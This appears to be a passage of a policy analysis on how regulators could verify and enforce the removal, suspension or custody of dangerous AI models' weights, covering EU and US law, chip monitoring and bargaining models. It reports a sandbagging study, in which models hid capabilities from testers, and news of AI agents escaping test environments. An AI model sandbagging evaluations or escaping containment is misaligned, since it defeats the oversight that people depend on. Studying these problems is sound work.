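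Their comparison of two nuclear bans suggests how to reduce the problem. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material with less intrusion than a ban on turning it into weapons, because production requires a few large plants that are hard to disguise, while a state could make the weapons quickly and at many military bases. The equivalent for AI would be to concentrate on large training runs and ask fewer questions about how a company uses its finished models. But if post-training gave GLM-5.3 most of its new skill at attack, as Z.ai's account implies, inspectors would have to watch some fairly small runs too.

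Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and proposes a requirement he calls filterability. It means that inspectors should learn whether the inspected party is complying and as little else as possible, and that the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley writes that researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but that this does not show the approach would hold up against a hostile state. He also warns that better analysis can make agreement harder, because software that finds a forbidden training run in a laboratory's records can also reveal the laboratory's research schedule. Future software may extract still more from the same records.

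### Training a capability out

If a developer trains a dangerous capability out of a model and keeps the rest of the model, an inspector has to test whether the capability is gone. A model that completes a forbidden task still has the capability, but if it fails, it may lack the capability, the tester may have prompted it badly, or the model may be concealing what it can do.

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study of how well testers could detect hidden capabilities. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. One of its methods consistently brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming, so an improvement did not prove concealment.

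Clean test results are still some evidence that an ability is gone. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the ability survives, and the tests would find a surviving ability 80% of the time. A clean result lowers that chance to about 17%. If the tests would find it only 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 38%. But nobody knows the tests' success rate for a new model. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that its measurement of the model's skill at software tasks depended heavily on how it treated the results, even though OpenAI was not trying to hide that skill.

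The evidence on removing capabilities is discouraging. The usual approach is unlearning, which means further training intended to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on dangerous biological knowledge in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They found that people with access to the weights could undo state-of-the-art unlearning with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to train the model. Unlearning had apparently made the knowledge harder to reach but had not removed it.

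Models that never saw the dangerous material do much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models withstood attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, which made them more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods after training. There was no observed loss of unrelated abilities, but the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a request.

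An intermediate option is to unlearn a capability and then train a fresh model to imitate the result. In experiments by Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues, reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the new model could resist attempts to restore the capability as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. A frontier developer would still need much of the computing it takes to train a new model.

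All three studies of removal used models far smaller than Mythos, and the first two were about biological knowledge, much of which comes from identifiable documents. Filtering may be less effective at removing the ability to find software flaws, if that ability comes with general programming skill. A developer could remove every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that works out attacks from its understanding of code. To prevent that, the developer might have to remove so much programming material that few customers would want the model.

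When a developer filters the training data, an inspector can examine that data and confirm that the developer trained the model on nothing else. This is a better check than trying to prove that a finished model lacks an ability. But Anthropic says it cannot share training information publicly, so the inspector would need access that developers guard closely.

### Witnessing a deletion

Before witnessing a deletion, an inspector needs a list of the model's copies, which should include backups, versions saved during training, compressed versions that need less computing power, and anything held by cloud companies. The inspector also has to check that the file is the real model, since a developer could delete a decoy. It would help to run the file and compare its answers with those of the model that customers used. The inspector can then record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed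 from its contents, and search the developer's storage for files with the same hash. This search can find exact copies but will miss any that have been even slightly altered.

A developer that has encrypted every copy can destroy the keys instead. This makes all the encrypted copies useless at once, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect a copy that someone decrypted earlier.

Computer scientists can even prove that a particular device has been erased. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik (2010) designed a way to do this for small devices in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*. The inspector sends enough random data to fill the whole memory, and the device must show that it holds all of it, which leaves no room for anything else. In principle, this could work for the much larger storage systems that hold weights. But it can't rule out a copy on a device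 the inspector hasn't been shown, and Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 terabytes, would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

The closest legal precedents come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has ordered several companies to destroy models built with data they obtained or used improperly. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos. The company had 90 days to do so and had to confirm it in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order did not require an outside expert to observe the deletion. The FTC's standard terms let it investigate any later suspicions by demanding further reports and documents and interviewing staff.

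Later orders went beyond the company's own files. In 2023, the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of face recognition in shops. It required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. That covers copies Rite Aid knew it had shared, but still relies on the recipients to comply.

A sworn statement may have been enough for Everalbum because the company had little reason to lie. It had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said that its newest face-recognition model used none of the app's data, so it could obey the order and stay in the same business. The developer in the deletion example, however, would save 35 by keeping a secret copy. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, the penalty would have to exceed 700 to deter this. Perjury charges help because they threaten the person who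 signs as well as the company. That person may refuse to sign without checking that the statement is true.

### Watching for a rebuild

Once the known copies are gone, the regulator also has to watch for a new model with the same ability. Most proposals rely on monitoring chips, because large training runs need thousands of them and few companies make them. The table lists the main tools. Its readiness estimates are based mostly on Scher and Thiergart, who wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of approaches still needed years of research.

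| Tool | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared data centres | That the declared chips are still there | Usable at once, with the owner's permission |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible if the few manufacturers and their governments cooperate |
| Limits on the connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
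| Re-running part of the declared work | That chips did what the register says | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Chips that report their location | That nobody has moved them | Needs chips that better resist tampering |
| Hardware that proves what it ran | That the work followed agreed rules | One version possible in under two years; needs longer to earn international trust |

The last and most ambitious tool is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which would record or restrict what the chip does and prove this to outsiders without revealing the details. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that existing commercial security designs would be good enough, because chipmakers rush products to market and design them to resist less determined attackers. Rival countries might also suspect each other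 of building in secret weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly, or making each chip pass its work through two processors, one from each side.

Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would catch at least one 63% of the time. With ten, the chance falls to 1%. Training a large model in secret would take many compromised devices, but they note that an attacker might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the system. Hardware checks are therefore better at catching a secret rebuild than a theft.

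In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how these measures fail as violations require less computing. They divide the task into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips from leaving the monitored system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They look for each measure's enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing below which the measure stops working. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

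Their estimates use the H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, as the unit. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building, so satellites can usually spot it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

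These figures hold only if nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say a determined cheat might conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and the two researchers think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

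The size below which a training run escapes detection matters because the computing needed for a given capability falls over time. If it falls sixfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in about 15 months and fewer than 3,000 in two years. A regulator relying on satellites would then be unable to detect it. The parties to an agreement could lower its computing limits, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection.

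Monitoring a single domestic developer is easier than monitoring a rival state. Inspectors can start with the company's electricity bills, chip purchases and cloud contracts, and a court can punish the company for leaving something out. Hidden data centres matter more when the developer will delete its model only if foreign rivals stop as well. None of these tools would reliably detect a stolen or hidden copy running on 64 chips.

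Some doubt will always remain, so regulators and developers have to decide how much they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. A regulator and a developer could reach a similar compromise. Inspectors could check for internal use and large retraining runs, and the law could rely on heavy penalties and whistleblowers to deter anyone from keeping a copy.

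## What can regulators order, and what can they credibly promise?

Penalties deter a developer from hiding a copy only if some authority has the legal power to impose them. The same powers determine what a developer loses by refusing a deal. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, and American officials may get a similar result through export controls or the courts. But no law written for AI clearly lets the Commission or American officials order a developer to destroy a model's weights because of what the model can do.

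### What the EU can demand

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission its strongest power. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Elsewhere, the Act defines withdrawing an AI system as keeping it from reaching the market, and recalling it as getting it back from customers or disabling it.

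The power to "request" these measures is stronger than the word suggests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes them as measures the Commission can require, and the Act allows it to fine a developer that doesn't comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

A fine of that size may not be enough to make a developer withdraw a model. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, and half of those come from one model, withdrawing that model for a year would cost it 10% of its sales, more than three times the maximum fine. The developer might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling, though the Commission could presumably fine it again, and many European customers would avoid a model that the Commission had declared dangerous.

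Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model leaves its weights on the developer's servers, so all three are suspensions. They apply only to the EU market, so a developer could comply while selling the same model elsewhere.

Before it acts, the Commission can demand documents, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* explains, and then test the model itself or appoint independent experts, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. It can request measures against a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 doesn't attach that condition to a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". No court has yet decided how much evidence a withdrawal requires.

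Article 93 also contains the closest thing in current law to the bargain in the deletion example. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The article does not bar a developer from offering to delete a model.

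In return, the Commission closes the developer's case but promises nothing about its rivals. Article 93 also doesn't list the conditions for reopening the case. Lawfare compares the procedure to one in EU competition law, which does list them: the Commission can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the company supplied misleading information. A developer about to delete a model would want similar limits in the Commission's decision.

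The competition cases also suggest that the Commission will punish a broken commitment. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer Windows users a choice of web browsers for five years. It failed to offer that choice to millions of users for more than a year, and the Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that the AI Office has also opened a channel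 for whistleblowers.

In early November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. There is no public sign that the Commission has requested a withdrawal or accepted binding commitments from anyone.

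Political pressure may make the Commission hesitate to use Article 93. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If she is right, developers are now learning how seriously to take Article 93, and a Commission that never uses it will have less to bargain with later.

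### Washington's voluntary system

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary system for testing models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government then choose together. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

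The order states only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement, though it is often described as ruling out mandatory licences. Another clause leaves every department's existing legal powers untouched. Lutnick could therefore demand an export licence from Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Under its final section, nobody can enforce any of the order against the government in court, so a developer that had read it as a promise would have had no remedy.

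Officials finished the testing framework in August but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the threshold for inclusion are classified, while the framework document is unclassified but private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The White House still hadn't released the document in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It makes sense to keep the tests secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to do badly on them. But secrecy about the rules is harder to justify, since a developer can't hold officials to a procedure the public has never seen. Companies can also decline to take part without penalty (The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026)).

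On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* (2026) quotes most of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the results.

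Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he compared it to a constitution. The accord has no penalties, and the published text doesn't require anyone to stop anything. Trump signed it too, but all the duties fall on the companies. The only hint about future treatment is a line saying it may make sense to turn the steps into "laws or regulations" over time. Amodei called the accord "a start" and told reporters that how to address the risks was still under discussion, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

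Officials and companies later agreed that the companies would have an internal team and an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These deadlines don't make the accord easier to enforce, but they do make it easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor.

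### States and courts

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls both transparency laws. Neither sets up a procedure for ordering a developer to stop, and a $1 million penalty wouldn't deter a developer that expects to lose $35 million by deleting a model.

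State officials can still use older laws. In Florida's case against OpenAI, a judge could require outside safety checks before any new release and hold the company in contempt if it skipped them. At the federal level, the FTC disclosed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their agents and what they tell the public, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The FTC has made companies delete models before, but only for misusing data. To get a model deleted because of its dangerous abilities, the FTC would have to persuade a court that those abilities make selling or keeping the model an unfair practice, a much less familiar argument.

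| Power | Can it compel a halt? | Could it require deletion? | Used against a dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Yes, within the EU | Perhaps, if the developer offers it | No |
| US export controls | In effect, though lawyers dispute the legal basis | No | Yes, in June 2026 |
| June 2 executive order and framework | No | No | OpenAI limited a release at officials' request |
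| September accord | No | No | No |
| California and New York frontier laws | No | No | No |
| Lawsuits under general law | Yes, if a judge agrees | Possibly; the FTC has required it over data | Florida's case is pending |

### How the power to stop a model changes the bargain

In the deletion example, at p = 0.4, keeping the weights is worth 35 to the developer and deletion is worth 20 to the regulator, so no payment can produce a deal. Suppose the regulator can sue for a deletion order, with an even chance of winning, and the lawsuit would cost each side 5. A developer that refuses to settle can expect 12.5, which is half of 35 (17.5) minus 5 in legal costs, so it would delete the model for any payment above 12.5. The regulator can expect 5 from the lawsuit, which is half of 20 (10) minus 5 in legal costs, so it would pay up to 15 to be sure of the deletion. Any price from 12.5 to 15 now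 suits both.

This deal leaves the two sides 15 worse off combined than keeping the model in storage, because the developer gives up 35 and the regulator gains 20. The threat of a lawsuit made refusal worse for the developer without making deletion more valuable. If 20 is an accurate measure of the danger to the public, the threat caused a real loss, but if it is too low, the threat corrected a mistake. A regulator that was certain to win the lawsuit could get the model deleted without paying anything, however much the model was worth.

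Developers therefore care both whether a regulator has the power to stop models and how that power is limited. A rule that a regulator may act only on published evidence of a specified danger reduces its leverage much more over a developer whose model is safe than over one whose model is dangerous. The regulator can also offer this limit as an assurance without spending anything.

### Why a letter binds so little

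In his June letter, Lutnick told Anthropic what the Commerce Department intended to do, but he could have written the opposite the next day. American courts rarely hold the government to an official's informal assurance. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder had asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. He relied on the employee's out-of-date answer and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress hadn't authorised the payments.

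A developer that deletes a model because of a promise in an official's letter could end up in the same position. The official may be sincere but lack the authority to make that promise. A commerce secretary, for example, can't promise what Congress will do about rival developers. The letter has some value as a public statement because breaking it would embarrass the official who signed it, though it wouldn't embarrass a successor.

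### Promises with more force

A statute is harder to withdraw because repealing it takes a vote in the legislature. In the earlier example, a 10% yearly chance that new officials would drop an assurance left it with a 66% chance of lasting four years, just short of the 70% the developer needed. If dropping it required a repeal, and only a quarter of the governments that wanted a repeal could pass one, the yearly risk would fall to 2.5% and the assurance would have a 90% chance of lasting four years.

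But no legislature can stop a later one from reversing its commitments. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, less than two years after it came into force, though Article 93 appears unchanged. Congress can also override a state legislature's promise. In June the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft federal bill that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

A government can also leave a statute in place and stop enforcing it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to act. This is a problem for a developer that relies mainly on the regulator to hold rivals to the same rule. The developer would be better protected if the statute also let companies or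 state attorneys general sue a rival that broke the rule.

Contracts work differently because they let the government change its mind but require it to pay damages if it breaks its promise. In the 1980s, American bank regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In exchange, the buyers could count goodwill, an accounting asset, towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the institutions that depended on it. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. The new law stayed in force, and the institutions spent several more years arguing over how much they were owed.

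Winstar is probably the closest American precedent for a deletion deal. Companies relied on a promise about future regulation when they took a costly step that was hard to undo, and a later Congress broke that promise. In the earlier example, the developer thought the regulator only 60% likely to keep its promise, and stood to lose an average of 5 by going first. If a contract paid the developer 20 if the promise were broken, it would gain an average of 3 instead. A payment of 12.5 would let it break even, so the damages don't have to cover its whole loss.

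The prospect of damages might reassure the developer more than it deters the regulator from breaking a promise. The United States generally pays court judgments from a central fund, so the officials responsible may not have to pay from their own budget. An agency also can't offer damages without legal authority to make the contract, and getting that authority might require an act of Congress.

A settlement approved by a court can last much longer than the government that signed it, because either side needs the judge's consent to change it. Court decrees from the late 1940s and early 1950s stopped the big Hollywood studios from owning cinemas, and a judge ended them only in 2020, at the Justice Department's request. A settlement that an agency approves itself is weaker. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing company, from selling a tool that generated customer reviews. A year later, under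 a new administration, the FTC set the order aside.

A court can hold a government to a settlement, as it can a company, but American judges are wary of decrees that constrain elected officials for long. A settlement also binds only the parties to it. If Anthropic deleted a model under a court-approved deal with California, the judge couldn't order OpenAI to do the same.

Licences can limit what a regulator may demand later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses new reactors for up to 40 years. It generally can't impose new requirements on a plant it has approved unless they add substantial protection that justifies their cost, although it can always require what is needed for adequate safety. A similar licence would give an AI developer some protection from hold-up. After deleting its flaw-finding model, the developer could keep selling its other models unless the regulator proved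 one of the listed grounds, such as a hidden copy. The protection would be incomplete because the licence would still need an exception for safety.

| Form of promise | What a later government must do to escape it | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency letter or executive order | Issue a new one | Usually nothing |
| Statute | Repeal it, or quietly stop enforcing it | Lobby; sue rivals directly if the statute allows it |
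| Contract with damages | Break it and pay | Collect money, perhaps years later |
| Court-approved settlement | Persuade a judge to change it | Oppose the change in court |
| Licence with stated grounds | Prove one of the grounds, or change the law | Demand evidence and appeal |

All but the letter and the executive order have a fair chance of outlasting a change of government. A contract or a licence suits a developer that fears for its own business, but only a statute can bind its domestic rivals.

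### Who should be able to stop a model?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would largely replace negotiation with legal requirements. The bill, which has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal AI department. It would assure each American developer that its domestic rivals had to stop too. *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill is far too broad and reports that Casar now gives priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. It is also hard to write a list of forbidden traits for a capability such as finding software flaws, which comes with ordinary programming skill.

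Amodei proposed a narrower power in June. Outside testers would assess every model above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if the results showed an unacceptable danger, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. He left open whether an agency or licensed private organisations should do the testing. He wrote that stricter measures might be needed later if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

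On October 15 Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California, who had asked a working group how to strengthen the state's AI laws. It suggested that judges make the final decision on whether to pause a dangerous model. Independent evaluators would report dangers to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court for a pause if catastrophic harm seemed near. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would pay for auditors through a state-run fund, which would make the auditors less dependent on the companies they inspect.

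A judge would have to hear evidence and give reasons, which Anthropic never got from the Commerce Department in June. Courts can limit delay when harm is imminent by issuing temporary orders within a day or so and hearing the full arguments afterwards. Lack of expertise is a bigger problem. Few judges could assess for themselves whether a bypass of a model's safeguards is minor, so they would depend heavily on the evaluators. Anthropic's proposal would still produce suspensions rather than permanent stops, because it asked for a power to pause.

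OpenAI's letter to Newsom five days later supported shutdown controls and auditors inside companies, but did not support court orders against risky models. Anthropic agreed that companies should be able to shut their models down quickly, but warned that a law limited to shutdowns could give false comfort. The disagreement matters for bargaining because a shutdown control that only the developer can use gives the regulator no extra leverage.

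Some critics worry more about the government than about the developers. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving officials a say in who gets early access to models could lead to the "weaponization" of that power against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic's experience this year makes that fear reasonable. Limiting the power to four risks would help, but an official with a grudge could still describe almost any model that is good at programming as a cyber risk. Independent testing and a right of appeal would protect a developer better than a short list of risks.

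Others suspect the developers of writing rules to suit themselves. AI Central argues that the companies that signed the September accord already had all four layers of control, so a law based on it would burden only smaller competitors and publishers of open-weight models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the big developers' safety campaign as an attempt to build a moat. The deadlines agreed later suggest that some signatories still had work to do. Amodei's proposals would also impose much more on Anthropic than the accord does, though a company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it.

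This criticism is a serious problem for any deletion deal, because the assurance a developer most wants is a rule that binds its rivals, and these critics fear such a rule. A regulator could answer part of the objection by banning the specific capability for everyone and leaving out general duties, such as board committees and audits, that cost a small company proportionately more. But a company that has already built and profited from a capability would still gain when the law stops others from building it.

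Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on stopping models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that the pace at which people and organisations adapt will largely determine AI's effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. In cybersecurity, building resilience would mean repairing software and helping hospitals and small banks protect themselves. The June 2 order includes some of these measures, such as a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can share information about software flaws and repair them.

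Resilience could also make a stop easier to agree. Suppose that better defences halved the harm from a stolen flaw-finding model, so that deletion was worth 10 to the regulator instead of 20. If those defences also meant that the developer's customers needed the model less, and p fell from 0.4 to 0.1, deletion would cost the developer only 5. The two sides could then agree on any price from 5 to 10, whereas no deal was possible before. This works for a capability that defenders can prepare for, but it is much less convincing for something like an engineered pandemic, where preparation takes many years and one failure could be catastrophic.

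### Is government leverage shrinking?

A regulator that waits may lose bargaining power. Amodei mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough about a new technology's effects to regulate it well until it is too entrenched to change easily. AI may be a severe case. Amodei notes that models needed only four years to progress from struggling with a single line of code to producing most of the leading AI companies' code, and that Congress can take several years to pass a single law.

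Regulators lose leverage as the government comes to depend on a developer's models. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models while the government was fighting the company, and each new use makes a stop more painful for the government. Developers are also getting richer. Basu reports that in September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company of that size can afford a long court case. Cheaper training also makes a secret rebuild harder to detect, and open-weight models put more capabilities beyond any regulator's reach.

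In the lawsuit example, a regulator could lose the chance of a deal by waiting. With an even chance of winning, it could get a deal by paying the developer between 12.5 and 15. If its chance falls to one in four within a year, the developer can expect 21.25 by refusing. The regulator can then expect nothing from suing and would pay at most 20, which is too little for the developer to accept.

Regulators can also gain leverage over time. The Commission had no power to fine these companies until August 2026, and California and the federal government are both considering new laws. Developers have become easier to find and pressure in some respects, because they depend on large data centres that need land, electricity and permits. Rugaber and colleagues report that these data centres have provoked opposition from voters of both parties. Officials also learn from each case, and their first demands,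 like those in June, are likely to be their clumsiest.

Whether governments' leverage is rising or falling probably depends on the capability. Their leverage over models' ability to find software flaws is already falling, because open-weight models have largely caught up. It may still be rising over the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Developers' expectations matter as much as the trend itself. A developer that expects the regulator to get weaker has a reason to keep talking and delete nothing, while one that expects the next serious incident to produce a law like Sanders and Casar's has a reason to settle now.

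## How can a regulator answer a demand for assurances first?

A regulator can answer a developer's demand for assurances in at least seven ways, and most of them can be combined. In the deletion example, when p = 0.4, deleting the flaw-finding model costs the developer $35 million and is worth $20 million to the regulator, so the regulator wouldn't pay enough to buy the deletion. The responses change those figures or reduce how much each side has to trust the other. No regulator is publicly known to have tried any of them to secure a permanent stop, so the evidence comes from theoretical models, a draft treaty and older bargains.

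### Suspend the model first

The regulator can order an immediate suspension, refuse to negotiate while the model is on sale, and leave for later whether the suspension should become permanent. The developer keeps its weights, so it can comply immediately and argue afterwards, as Anthropic did in June. A suspension also removes the reward for stalling, because the developer earns nothing from the model during the talks.

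The regulator has a reason to hurry too, because thieves can still steal stored weights. That risk amounts to 20 a year in expected harm, or about 1.7 a month. If the regulator lets a suspension continue for a year, the public bears a full year of the risk that deletion would have removed.

A regulator that already has most of what it wants from a suspension may lose interest in the talks and never lift it, leaving the developer with something close to a permanent stop without compensation. An expiry date reduces this risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten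 its limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The technical body could also pause a single training run for as long as it thought necessary, and this power is the greater risk to a developer because it has no time limit.

Developers will object that rivals keep working during a suspension. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two AI powers whose results are somewhat reassuring. The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because about 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. These inputs are illustrative, and leads in finding flaws may be shorter, as GLM-5.3's quick progress on exploits suggests. Still, a suspension of a few weeks is unlikely to erase a developer's lead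 of several months.

### Put the weights in custody

Custody means storing the weights with a third party or under a joint lock, so that neither side alone can use or destroy them. Suppose this cuts the yearly chance of theft or unauthorised use from 2% to 0.4%. The regulator's expected loss falls from 20 to 4, a gain of 16. The developer can still get the model back, so custody costs it only 3 in delays and administration. Any payment between 3 and 16 leaves both sides better off, even at p = 0.4, where no payment would make deletion acceptable to both.

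Custody also makes cheating less tempting. With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty for secretly keeping a deleted model had to exceed 700. A developer that secretly keeps its own copy of a model held in custody saves at most 3, so a penalty just above 60 is enough.

To set this up, the developer would encrypt the weights, delete its working copies and split the key. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three shares can rebuild it but a single share reveals nothing about it. Who can reopen the vault depends on who holds the shares.

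| Who must agree to open it | Risk for the developer | Risk for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | None | The developer restarts the model whenever it likes |
| The developer and the regulator | The regulator refuses for ever or loses its share, which amounts to deletion | The developer destroys a model that defenders may need |
| Any two of the developer, the regulator and a custodian | The regulator and the custodian use the model without permission | The developer and the custodian reopen it without permission |
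| All three | Either of the others blocks it for ever | The same |

Only the two-of-three arrangement fully fits the definition of custody. It also needs copies of the encrypted file in several places so that nobody can destroy them all. But it makes the custodian very powerful. A cloud company has the right equipment but may invest in the developer or compete with it. A government laboratory has good security, but a company that is suing the Pentagon, as Anthropic is, would hardly trust one. Iran once accepted Turkey as the holder of its uranium, and a developer might similarly prefer a custodian in a country with no stake in the dispute.

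The vault must also open quickly, since the developer may need the weights at short notice. If half the model's value were lost to disputes over reopening, the developer would lose another 20 from custody at p = 0.4. That is more than the regulator gains, so the deal would fail. The two sides could let the custodian and the developer open the vault within two days in a listed emergency, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals, and require the regulator's consent for commercial use. The custodian could also run the model for approved defenders without the weights leaving the vault.

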